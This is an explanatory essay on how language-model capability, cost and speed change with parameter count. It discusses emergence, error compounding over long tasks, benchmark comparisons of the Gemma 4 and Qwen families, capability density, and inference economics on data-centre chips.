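In 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which every model below a certain size scores near chance, with no sign of a trend, while larger models do well. They called such abilities emergent. If they were right, on some tasks a small model would have none of a large model's ability, rather than slightly less of it, and its developers would get no warning that a larger model would succeed.

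Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. Take a sum whose answer is ten tokens long, and give credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right independently, the score is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
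| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per token improves steadily down the table, but accuracy on whole answers barely changes for a long stretch and then rises rapidly.

Later work supports much of this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that their Mamba models never beat chance on a hard set of science questions, even though their loss on the correct answers fell smoothly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* relies on the same fact. Its smaller models score near zero on maths word problems and programming tasks, so it instead measures the probability they give to a reference answer.

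The format of the questions matters too. People had often cited MMLU as an example of unpredictable emergence, and Held and colleagues tried three ways of asking its questions:

| Format | Share of variance that scale explains | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model picks a letter | 28% | 82.0% |
| Model sees no options, and testers compare the probability of each answer's text | 68% | 57.7% |
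| Model sees lettered options, and testers compare the probability of letter and text together | 61% | 81.3% |

With the third format, MMLU scores improved smoothly with scale, and accuracy barely dropped. Part of the apparent jump in knowledge therefore came from the question format.

But *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes from the literature that better metrics reduce the jumps without eliminating them, and some researchers describe certain breakthroughs as "stubbornly emergent".

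Schaeffer's argument also matters more to a forecaster than to a user. A program with one wrong token in ten may not run, so for somebody who needs working programs, the small model's near-zero score is accurate. But the smooth curve shows that the model is partway to writing working programs, so a moderately larger one, or perhaps several more attempts, might succeed.

### How regular the scores are

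Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether each score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to classify.

Size can still help on tasks in the irregular 61%. This test counts even a clean S-curve as irregular, because nobody can extrapolate it from its flat end. Some of the irregularity also comes from how researchers set up the comparison. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared in a second study with a wider range. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used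 more answer options.

Even the choice of text for measuring the loss can change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversation about a passage. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but the C4 models did when they measured it on code.

Held and colleagues think evaluation choices like these explain most of the disagreement between studies, and Lourie's group accepts that better technique may make the trends more reliable. For now, an average over many tasks is decent evidence of how much ability a smaller model loses, though a single benchmark is weak evidence.

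Small models are also at a disadvantage in these comparisons because they are harder to tune. *Small-Scale Experiments* tried many random combinations of the settings that control training, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying only a few settings therefore tends to handicap the small model more than the large one, which makes size look more important than it is. But these models are tiny by commercial standards, and the problem shrinks as models grow.

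### What a smaller model loses first

An average score can hide a large drop in one ability behind a small drop in another. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for such differences between factual knowledge and programming, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. Like Hoffmann's group, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, choosing from sizes between 40 million and 8 billion parameters. For each budget, they found the size with the lowest loss separately for answers to knowledge questions and for code.

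The best model size for knowledge was larger than the best size for code. So with a fixed training budget, a developer who chooses a smaller model and more text will tend to get a model that is better at programming and worse at recalling facts.

The training data might have caused this, since it contained about 58% factual documents and only 20% code. So they repeated the smallest-budget experiment, varying the factual share from 22% to 85% and the code share from 11% to 84%. More text on a skill raised the best model size for that skill. But when each skill had the same share of the text, the best size for knowledge was still larger than the best size for code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress, which is plausible because one rule of Python syntax applies to millions of programs, while a person's date of birth helps with questions about one person.

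The differences in the best model size are moderate. Roberts and colleagues also measured loss on general web text, which tracked the knowledge results, and on a large collection of code, which tracked the programming results. Choosing one measure over the other changed the best size by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest.

These figures show where the best size lies, but not how many points a model loses on each skill when it shrinks, and programming is only one kind of reasoning. Still, the direction agrees with the storage experiments and with Zhou and colleagues' results on knowledge.

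Roberts's results also limit the rule that equal loss means equal ability. If two models trained on the same budget have the same loss on general text, but one is smaller than the best size and the other is larger, these results imply that the larger one should know more facts and the smaller one should write better code. Mayilvahanan's main plots average the loss over several tests, which could easily hide this trade-off.

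The effect of scale also differs by subject. Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations of compute. On one collection, the loss on MMLU's science and engineering questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over that range, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to a projected 1.61. The gap narrowed to some degree on all three collections, so a cut in scale raises loss more in law and philosophy than in physics.

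Some gaps between varieties of English grew as compute increased. Compared with American English, the models' relative disadvantage on Canadian English shrank by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, but it grew by 0.3 to 0.8 points on Nigerian English and by 0.5 to 0.9 on Sri Lankan English. Varieties with more speakers online improved faster (a correlation of over 0.8 across ten varieties). A Nigerian user therefore loses a little less, proportionally, by choosing a small model, but only because a large model helps less with Nigerian English. Held's main experiments increased model size and training text together, so they don't show how much of these changes comes from size alone.

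### Small differences over long tasks

Most benchmarks ask short questions, and much useful work takes many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to get the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

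H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps for a 50% chance of success | Steps for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, the length of task a model can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate, so a model with ten times the errors completes tasks a tenth as long. Two models that get 98% and 99% of steps right look almost identical on a short test, but the first has an even chance of finishing 34 steps and the second 69. On this measure, the 98% model could fairly be called half as good.

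To see whether real models behave like this, Sinha's group designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model gets a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The group tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. They told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

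All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept the total right for many more turns. A one-turn test would have shown little of this difference. The researchers tested too few sizes to fit a scaling law, but they saw no sign that the gains were shrinking. The pattern also held when the models could reason in writing before answering.

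The independence assumption failed, however, because the models got less accurate as they went along. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a correct total by turn 15. At a constant 99% per step it would have lasted 69 turns. Its average accuracy per step must have been below about 95.5% to fall under 50% by turn 15.

Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model sees, to separate the effect of the record's length from the effect of mistakes in it. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. This drop was smaller in larger models and almost absent in those with over 200 billion parameters. When they put mistakes into the record, accuracy fell further with each increase in the number of mistakes, and larger model size did not prevent this. A language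 model continues the text in front of it, so a record full of errors makes another error more likely.

The formula is therefore too optimistic for a small model that doesn't write out its reasoning. Such a model makes more mistakes to begin with, and each mistake makes another more likely.

Recovery from mistakes is one of two other departures from the formula that work in the opposite direction. An agent that writes software can run its program, see an error message and fix the fault. If a model with 99% accuracy per step repairs nine of every ten mistakes without using extra steps, it performs like one with 99.9% accuracy and has an even chance of finishing 693 steps. Sinha's measure does not account for repairs, and telling the models to check their answers did not fully stop earlier errors from leading to new ones.

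Mistakes also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose a model is perfect on half its tasks and 98% accurate per step on the rest. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, for which the formula gives a completion rate of 50% on 69-step tasks and 0.1% on 693-step tasks. The model would actually complete 62% and 50% of them. An average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how a model will do on any one long task.

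Writing out reasoning made a bigger difference than size. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which write out their reasoning before each answer, were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Another test required models to add up many numbers in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, which has about 670 billion parameters, could not complete four steps, while R1, the thinking version of the same model, completed over 100. Majority voting over several answers helped only slightly.

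These results come from one artificial task and models from 2025. Sinha's group points out that success at this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, because those have steps of varying difficulty and more than one right way to proceed. The group also found that errors led to further errors in more realistic tests, including one on web shopping.

### Do abilities crowd together near the floor?

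If a small drop in loss can double the length of task a model completes, perhaps the number of tasks it can do also grows faster than the loss suggests. An undated blog post, *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, offers this idea as one of four explanations for differences in human ability. Human brains differ in size by less than a factor of two, so if brains follow scaling laws like those of language models, people should be nearly equal in ability, but they don't appear to be. On this explanation, humans are at a point on the curve where a tiny improvement in loss makes many more tasks solvable. As loss nears its floor, the remaining patterns are subtle, and many difficult tasks may depend on them.

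The post also suggests that this effect could exactly cancel the diminishing returns, so that the number of solvable tasks is proportional to the number of parameters. In Hoffmann's formula, the part of the loss due to limited size falls as N^−0.34, so the number of solvable tasks would have to grow nearly eightfold each time that part of the loss halves. The theory of Michaud and colleagues, in which skills grow in proportion to parameters, has this property. But nobody has counted solvable tasks in a way that would test the post's suggestion, and any count depends on which tasks are included. The post's author is also unsure, and thinks harmful mutations probably explain part of the human differences.

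The blogger nostalgebraist had used a similar picture to reach a less hopeful conclusion. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), he accepts that larger models will keep reaching lower losses, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities, but he doubts that lower loss makes models smarter "fast enough to matter". He suggests that most of the abilities we care about may come only with the last small reduction in loss before the floor, and that getting there may take a hundred more tenfold increases in scale.

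Both writers allow that many abilities may appear within a narrow range of loss near the floor, so the main question is how close today's models are to that range. A small model's extra 0.1 nats of loss makes it fail many more tasks if today's models are already there, but if they are still far away, the small and large models lack nearly the same abilities.

nost had some evidence that size was adding little. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. The comparison was uneven, since BERT-Large had received extra training on each task and GPT-3 had only seen some examples in its prompt. He concluded that either prompts were hiding much of GPT-3's ability or the extra size had bought very little, and that nobody knew which. He also noted that larger models are better at guessing what a prompt is asking for, so a higher score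 need not mean more skill at the task itself. Held's experiments with question formats later showed how much the way of asking can matter.

After reading many thousands of samples, his impression was that larger models mostly go longer without a blunder, rather than gaining new abilities. That fits Sinha's results well, but it fits emergence less well. In a note added before publication, he acknowledged early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, in which two of the four examples shown improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. He also wrote that he no longer endorsed everything in the post.

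It predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that little would come of it. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but this doesn't settle the argument about size, because DeepSeek's jump from fewer than four steps to over a hundred came from training a model to reason in writing, without adding parameters.

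## Comparisons of released models

Training experiments can vary size alone, but most of their models are small and hardly anyone uses them. Thousands of released models have public test scores, but a larger model usually also comes from a different year or company and has different training text and post-training (later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and to reason in writing). Developers have also trained many small models on the outputs of large ones.

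OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the parameter counts of their leading closed models, so the reliable comparisons all come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure.

### Five sizes of Gemma 4

The cleanest comparison is between models of different sizes in the same family. Google DeepMind tested the five Gemma 4 models, released from April 2026, on the same benchmarks, and Nexairi lists the parameter counts for four of them. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of factual recall. AIME is a school mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. In Tau2, the model acts as a customer-service agent and uses software tools over a long conversation.

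| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Tau2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 | 30.7 | 85.2% | 89.2% | 80.0% | 84.3% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25.2 | 3.8 | 82.6% | 88.3% | 77.1% | 82.3% | 68.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | about 12 | about 12 | 77.2% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 78.8% | 69.0% |
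| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 4.5 | 69.4% | 42.5% | 52.0% | 58.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 | 2.3 | 60.0% | 37.5% | 44.0% | 43.4% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025, no written reasoning) | 27 | 27 | 67.6% | 20.8% | 29.1% | 42.4% | 16.2% |

For E2B and E4B, the active column shows what Google calls effective parameters. These exclude large lookup tables, which take up memory but need little arithmetic.

The 31B model has 13 times as many active parameters as E2B, or 6 times as many in total. Spreading the difference in scores evenly over that range gives the average gain from a tenfold increase:

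| Benchmark | Points per tenfold increase in active parameters | Points per tenfold increase in total parameters | Log-odds per tenfold increase in active parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 22 | 32 | 1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32 | 46 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36 | 52 | 1.7 |
| Tau2 | 47 | 67 | 2.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 46 | 66 | 2.3 |

These are averages over one family, and the gains were uneven. The AIME score rose by 35 points between E4B and the 12B model but by only 12 between the 12B and 31B models. (The 12B model is also missing from an earlier version of Google's card, so its recipe may differ a little.)

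If the earlier formula for long tasks holds here, the Tau2 scores of 76.9% for the 31B model and 24.5% for E2B imply that the 31B model makes about a fifth as many mistakes per step. It could then handle tasks about five times as long. It has 13 times the active parameters, so the gain is less than proportional, but a user would notice it much more than a 5% difference in loss.

The mixture-of-experts model, 26B-A4B, shows how much the comparison depends on whether one counts all parameters or only those used per token. It uses slightly fewer parameters per token than E4B but scores 88.3% on AIME against E4B's 42.5%. On most of these tests it is close to the dense 31B model, which does about eight times as much arithmetic per token. The gap is wider on harder material. Google DeepMind reports that the dense model scores 19.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions,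 and the mixture scores 8.7%. The gap in log-odds is 0.9, compared with 0.1 on AIME, so the wider gap isn't just an effect of the test being hard.

The gap between the two models also varies across agent tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page reports nearly equal scores on the retail part of Tau2, at 86.4% and 85.5%, but their overall averages imply averages of about 72% and 60% on the other two parts. Testing only the retail tasks would therefore make the mixture-of-experts model look about as capable as the other model.

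In these results, scores fall least with size on MMLU-Pro, the test that depends most on knowledge. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier evidence that small models lose facts first, because MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, and a model that reasons in writing can eliminate some answers without having memorised the fact. Gemma 3 27B, the older model in the last row of the table, has about twelve times as many active parameters as E2B, but E2B beats it on every test except MMLU-Pro. A year of better training, including training to reason in writing, made up for the difference in size on mathematics, programming and agent tasks, but not on MMLU-Pro.

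### A flatter family, and the effect of distillation

The larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, from early 2026, have much closer scores. On MMLU-Pro, the *Qwen3.5 27B* model card lists scores of 86.7% for a model with 122 billion total parameters and 10 billion active, 86.1% for a dense model with 27 billion parameters, and 85.3% for a model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active.

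Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of new models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. The largest model in the family scored 45 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, 2026). In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the 27B model 37 without written reasoning, 5 points lower than with it, so its score with reasoning was 42. The two models are therefore 3 points apart, although the largest has fifteen times as many total parameters. The 27B model has more active parameters, however, because the largest model uses only 17 billion per token.

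Scores drop sharply only at the bottom of the size range. On MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning about images, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 69.2% for the 9B model, 65.4% for the 4B and 25.8% for the 0.8B. The score fell by about 4 points between 9 and 4 billion parameters, and by about 40 between 4 and 0.8 billion. This pattern fits an S-shaped curve, and it means that a figure for "points lost per tenfold cut" is useful only if the size range and the test are given.

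Distillation could also narrow the score gap between the small and large models in a family. A small model can learn from a large one by copying its probabilities or by training on text it generated. Alibaba has described distilling its smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones, and Google has described using distillation for Gemma 3. A distilled model's score depends partly on the size of the model it was distilled from, so the gap between the two understates how much performance the developer would lose by training only small models.

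This matters for who will have access to advanced AI. A good distilled model shows that a small network can hold the ability, and anyone who downloads the model can use it, but someone with only enough compute for a small model might not have been able to make it.

### Frontier models shrank, then grew again

The best language models grew until 2023. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion, though OpenAI has never confirmed that figure. Erdil (2024) argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the trend then reversed, and estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. If ability depended mainly on size, the best models should have kept growing.

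Erdil inferred these sizes from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens per second and cost $30. He modelled the cost of serving scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia chips rented at $3 an hour, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He said the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. His figure for Sonnet is less certain, because it ran at only 60 tokens per second and he had to assume Anthropic's markup.

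Open models are better evidence because their sizes are public. By late 2024, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both scored higher overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

Erdil gave four main reasons for the change:

- Demand jumped after ChatGPT, so the cost of running models began to matter more than the cost of training them. That favoured overtraining and distillation.
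- Developers moved from Kaplan's scaling law to Hoffmann's, which favours smaller models.
- Models began to reason at length before answering, which made cheap, fast tokens more valuable.
- Developers began paying for expensive synthetic training text, which gave them a way to spend more compute on training without enlarging the model.

Only the second is a one-time correction, but Erdil also expected demand to grow more slowly than it had after GPT-4, and he doubted that very small models could keep improving indefinitely. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Nobody outside the companies can check the first forecast for closed models, but the largest open models have grown. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters in July 2025, and Willison reports that the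 company announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, a year later.

Most of this growth is in total parameters. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion, both far fewer than GPT-3 used in 2020. Developers have found a way to make models store more without doing more arithmetic for each token. This makes sense if knowledge needs storage and models can reason by writing more tokens.

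### Capability per parameter

Xiao and colleagues, in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), tried to measure how quickly small models catch up. They used a family of reference models to fit one curve relating size to loss and another relating loss to benchmark scores. From these curves, they estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match each released model's score. A model's capability density is that number divided by its actual parameter count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that matches an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among open models doubled roughly every three months.

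The Gemma table allows a rough check of whether density doubles every three months, with Gemma 4 as the reference family. At that rate, Gemma 4 would be nearly 20 times as dense as Gemma 3, which was released thirteen months earlier. Gemma 3 27B scored 67.6% on MMLU-Pro, between Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. Interpolation suggests that a Gemma 4 model with about 4 billion active parameters would match it, which makes Gemma 4 about 7 times as dense on that test, or less than 4 times by total parameters. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma 3 27B scored just below E2B, so Gemma 4 is at least 12 times as dense by active parameters. On AIME, Gemma 3 27B scored too far below E2B to estimate a ratio.

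A model's density therefore depends on the test, the reference family and which parameters one counts. Some of Gemma's gain comes from written reasoning, which the older model did not use. This reasoning makes each parameter look more capable, but answers take more tokens.

The law also describes the best model at each date, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer shrinks a model using today's methods. Better training generally helps large models too, so a small model that matches last year's large one may be as far behind this year's large one as small models were before.

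### Ceilings that move and ceilings that don't

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) combined benchmark scores from about 100 public models trained with different recipes. A few underlying factors accounted for nearly all the variation in scores. Within each model family, these factors rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Each family had its own line because families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. An S-shaped curve then related the factors to scores on harder tasks. This method accounts for some of the differences between recipes, but it measures the effect of compute, which combines model size with the amount of training text.

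Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied what performance a developer could attain with good post-training. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and over 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026. For each level of training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the boundary.

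In a separate analysis they used parameter count in place of compute, and let the effect of size change over time. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (mostly knowledge) | 15% | 52% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that size still limits knowledge, while small models are approaching the top score in mathematics. In support of this, they find that models without post-training already score close to the boundary on knowledge tests but well below it on mathematics and instruction following. Post-training can teach a model to use what it already knows, but it apparently adds few facts.

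The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, though, because the knowledge ceiling more than tripled over the whole period and was stable only over the shorter intervals of the first analysis. The measured ceiling also depends on the test procedure. Google reports 77.2% on MMLU-Pro for Gemma 4 12B, far above the 52% ceiling for models of about that size. Gemma 4 came out after the study's data ended, but the test procedure probably explains more of the gap. Zhang's group followed the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores MMLU-Pro by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, without letting it reason first.

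Size still matters in mathematics. The late-period fit gives size a coefficient of 0.76 for mathematics and 0.47 for MMLU-Pro. If the logarithm in the formula is natural, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 1.75 to the log-odds in mathematics and 1.1 in MMLU-Pro, close to the figures for Gemma 4. The same fit would put a 1.3-billion-parameter model at about 73% in mathematics, a 13-billion model at 94% and a 130-billion model at 99%. Large models have little room to improve on this test because small ones already get most of it right.

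### Did a 27-billion model beat a 753-billion one?

In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a good laptop. The investor Tunguz wrote that it scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, a point above GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Those two scores come from different versions of the index. The 51 for GLM-5.2 comes from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), which used version 4.1 in June. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved all its published scores to version 4.1.1, and its *GLM-5.2 vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B* gives GLM-5.2 a 53 on that version. The small model was one point behind, as Willison (2026) correctly reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

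Qwen scores only one point below GLM-5.2, a remarkable result given that GLM-5.2 is 28 times its size. The difference in computation is much smaller, because GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts that uses 40 billion parameters per token, only 1.5 times as many as Qwen. GLM-5.2's extra parameters mostly let it store more information.

Release date and training also matter. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1, which is the same size. Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, which is about six months older than Qwen3.8-27B and 4.5 times as large, scored 33 on version 4.1.1. Raschka (2026), who keeps a catalogue of model designs, warns that a difference in index scores can't be attributed to a particular design choice, because training data, post-training, tools and reasoning settings also affect the score.

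The index has since changed again, and on version 5.0.2, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page lists the same model at 20 with its highest reasoning setting and 10 with reasoning turned off. The fall from 52 to 20 reflects harder tests. The gap between 20 and 10 is more informative because it shows that half of the small model's score depends on reasoning at length.

The index also favours small models because of what it leaves out. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it consists mainly of English text tasks in office work, programming and science, and the company reports multilingual ability separately. Accuracy on a test of factual recall, without answer options or tools, makes up 10% of the total. GLM-5.2 got 25% on that test in June, so its factual recall would contribute about 2.5 points to its index score. A small model could lack most of those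 facts and make up the difference with slightly better programming. A near tie on this index is therefore a poor guide for somebody who wants answers about obscure people or places, for instance in Yoruba.

Other reports of small models beating larger ones need the same checks. *Qwen3.5 Small tops mobile-sized open models* notes that Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.7 on GPQA Diamond against 80.1 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model 13.5 times its size. But gpt-oss-120B is older and uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, so Qwen3.5-9B is the larger model by active parameters.

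### Problems on which smaller models do better

A small model can beat a large one on particular questions while losing on average. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks, and compared models of up to 10 billion parameters with models of 70 billion or more. The large models did better on 715 problems (48.1%) and the small ones on 115 (7.7%), where they led by an average of 28 points.

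Hakim's explanation is that large models talk themselves out of the right answer. On the 115 problems they wrote 59% more tokens than the small ones (202 against 127). He suggests that this comes from post-training in which human raters reward thorough answers, although he did not test that. To test whether length caused the errors, he ran seven models on the same problems again, with prompts that asked for short answers:

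| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

Asking for only the final answer narrowed the small models' lead further, to 7.8 points, but both groups did worse than with brief answers. Asking for brief answers put the large models ahead on the problems from two of the benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of science, but slightly increased the small models' lead on a reading test.

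The experiment has a serious weakness, because Hakim chose the 115 problems on which large models did worse than small ones, and then used them to explain that gap. Some of the large models' mistakes may have depended on the exact wording of the ordinary prompt, so almost any change to it could have improved their scores. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal this, because the models always chose the most probable next token and would make the same mistakes each time. A fairer test would have included a reworded prompt that didn't ask for brevity, and would have tried the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems.

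The two reversals are also based on small samples, of 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems. Two of the four "large" models in the second experiment had 32 and 67 billion parameters, below Hakim's own threshold. He acknowledges choosing the large models partly because they tended to give overlong answers.

Overlong answers may well explain some of the large models' failures. But on these easy benchmarks, with a simple prompt, the large models did better on about six times as many problems as the small ones did. Size made little or no difference on most of the rest, including 17% of all problems, which every model got right, and another 10%, which every model got wrong.

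## How speed and cost change with size

A dense model with a tenth of the parameters of a larger one costs about a tenth as much to run per token. But when each model runs on the number of chips that suits it best, the smaller one generates text only about three times as fast. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derived this result from how data centres run models.

### One chip

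To produce a token, a chip has to move every weight from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and then perform about 2N operations. It can do both jobs at the same time, so the slower job sets the token latency, t, which is the time between one output token and the next:

t = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, B is the bytes the memory delivers per second, and C is the operations the chip performs per second. The batch size, b, is the number of requests the chip processes together.

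Each second, Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can read 3.3 trillion bytes from memory and perform about 10¹⁵ operations. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so reading it takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic to generate one token for one request takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip that serves one person at a time therefore spends nearly all its time reading parameters from memory.

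Batching uses the idle circuits. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch, so extra requests add no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. That happens at b = pC/2B, or about 300 requests on an H100. Smaller batches cost more per token and return answers no faster. Beyond this size, adding requests slows every answer without lowering the cost per token. The formula does not include N, so the best batch size is the same for small and large models.

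Both terms of the latency formula are proportional to N, and so is the cost. At the best batch size, each token takes 2N/C seconds of chip time. For the 8-billion model that is 16 microseconds, or about 0.9 cents per million tokens at Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour. Serving one request at a time would cost about $2.70. (Real services reach neither the chip's rated speed nor a perfectly full batch.)

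On one chip, a model with a tenth of the parameters should be ten times as fast and cost a tenth as much, but in measurements of small models, size affected speed much less. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) timed three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, on a single H100. The 2-billion-parameter model generated 61.8 tokens per second, the 4-billion model 47.8 and the 8-billion model 47.3. The largest took 21 milliseconds per token, although reading its weights at two bytes each should take about 5. Most of the time probably went on fixed overheads, such as starting each calculation, which better software can reduce.

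### Many chips

A company serving a model can split it over several chips so that each reads only a share of the weights, but the chips then need time to exchange results. Erdil's simplest model of this trade-off counts only the delay in sending messages between chips and ignores how much data they contain.

1. Each layer of a standard transformer has four matrix multiplications that must happen in order. After each one, the chips add up their partial results.
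2. With G chips, the efficient arrangement cuts each matrix both lengthways and crossways, so each addition involves about √G chips. If they pass messages round a ring, one addition takes 2(√G − 1) hops.
3. A hop takes about a microsecond. Let c be the number of layers times four hops' worth of delay, and let R = pN/B be the time one chip would need to read the whole model. At the best batch size, the token latency is then t = 2c(√G − 1) + R/G.
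4. Adding chips shrinks the reading time, R/G, but lengthens the message delay. The latency is lowest where the two effects balance, at c/√G = R/G², which gives G = (R/c)^(2/3).
5. Putting that number of chips back into the formula gives a minimum latency of 3c^(2/3)R^(1/3) − 2c.
6. The last term is fairly small for large models. Since c is proportional to depth (the number of layers) and R to N, the minimum latency grows as depth^(2/3) × N^(1/3).
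7. Developers usually make larger models both deeper and wider. In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, depth grew roughly as N^(1/4), so depth^(2/3) grows as N^(1/6). Multiplying by N^(1/3) gives N^(1/2), which means that latency grows as the square root of size.

For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, c is 0.128 milliseconds and R is 4.8. It runs fastest on 11 chips, at 966 tokens per second, compared with about 206 on one chip. Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, runs fastest on 26 chips, at 234 tokens per second.

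These two maxima differ by a factor of 4.1, while the square-root rule predicts a factor of 3.0 for models whose sizes differ by a factor of 8.75. The main reason for the discrepancy is that the 70-billion-parameter model is 2.5 times as deep as the smaller one, whereas it would be only 1.7 times as deep if depth grew as N^(1/4). The square-root rule therefore depends on how developers shape their models. By Erdil's formula, cutting the depth by a factor of eight at constant size makes a model up to four times as fast. Since depth hardly affected the loss in Kaplan's experiments, a developer who cared mostly about speed could build wide, shallow models.

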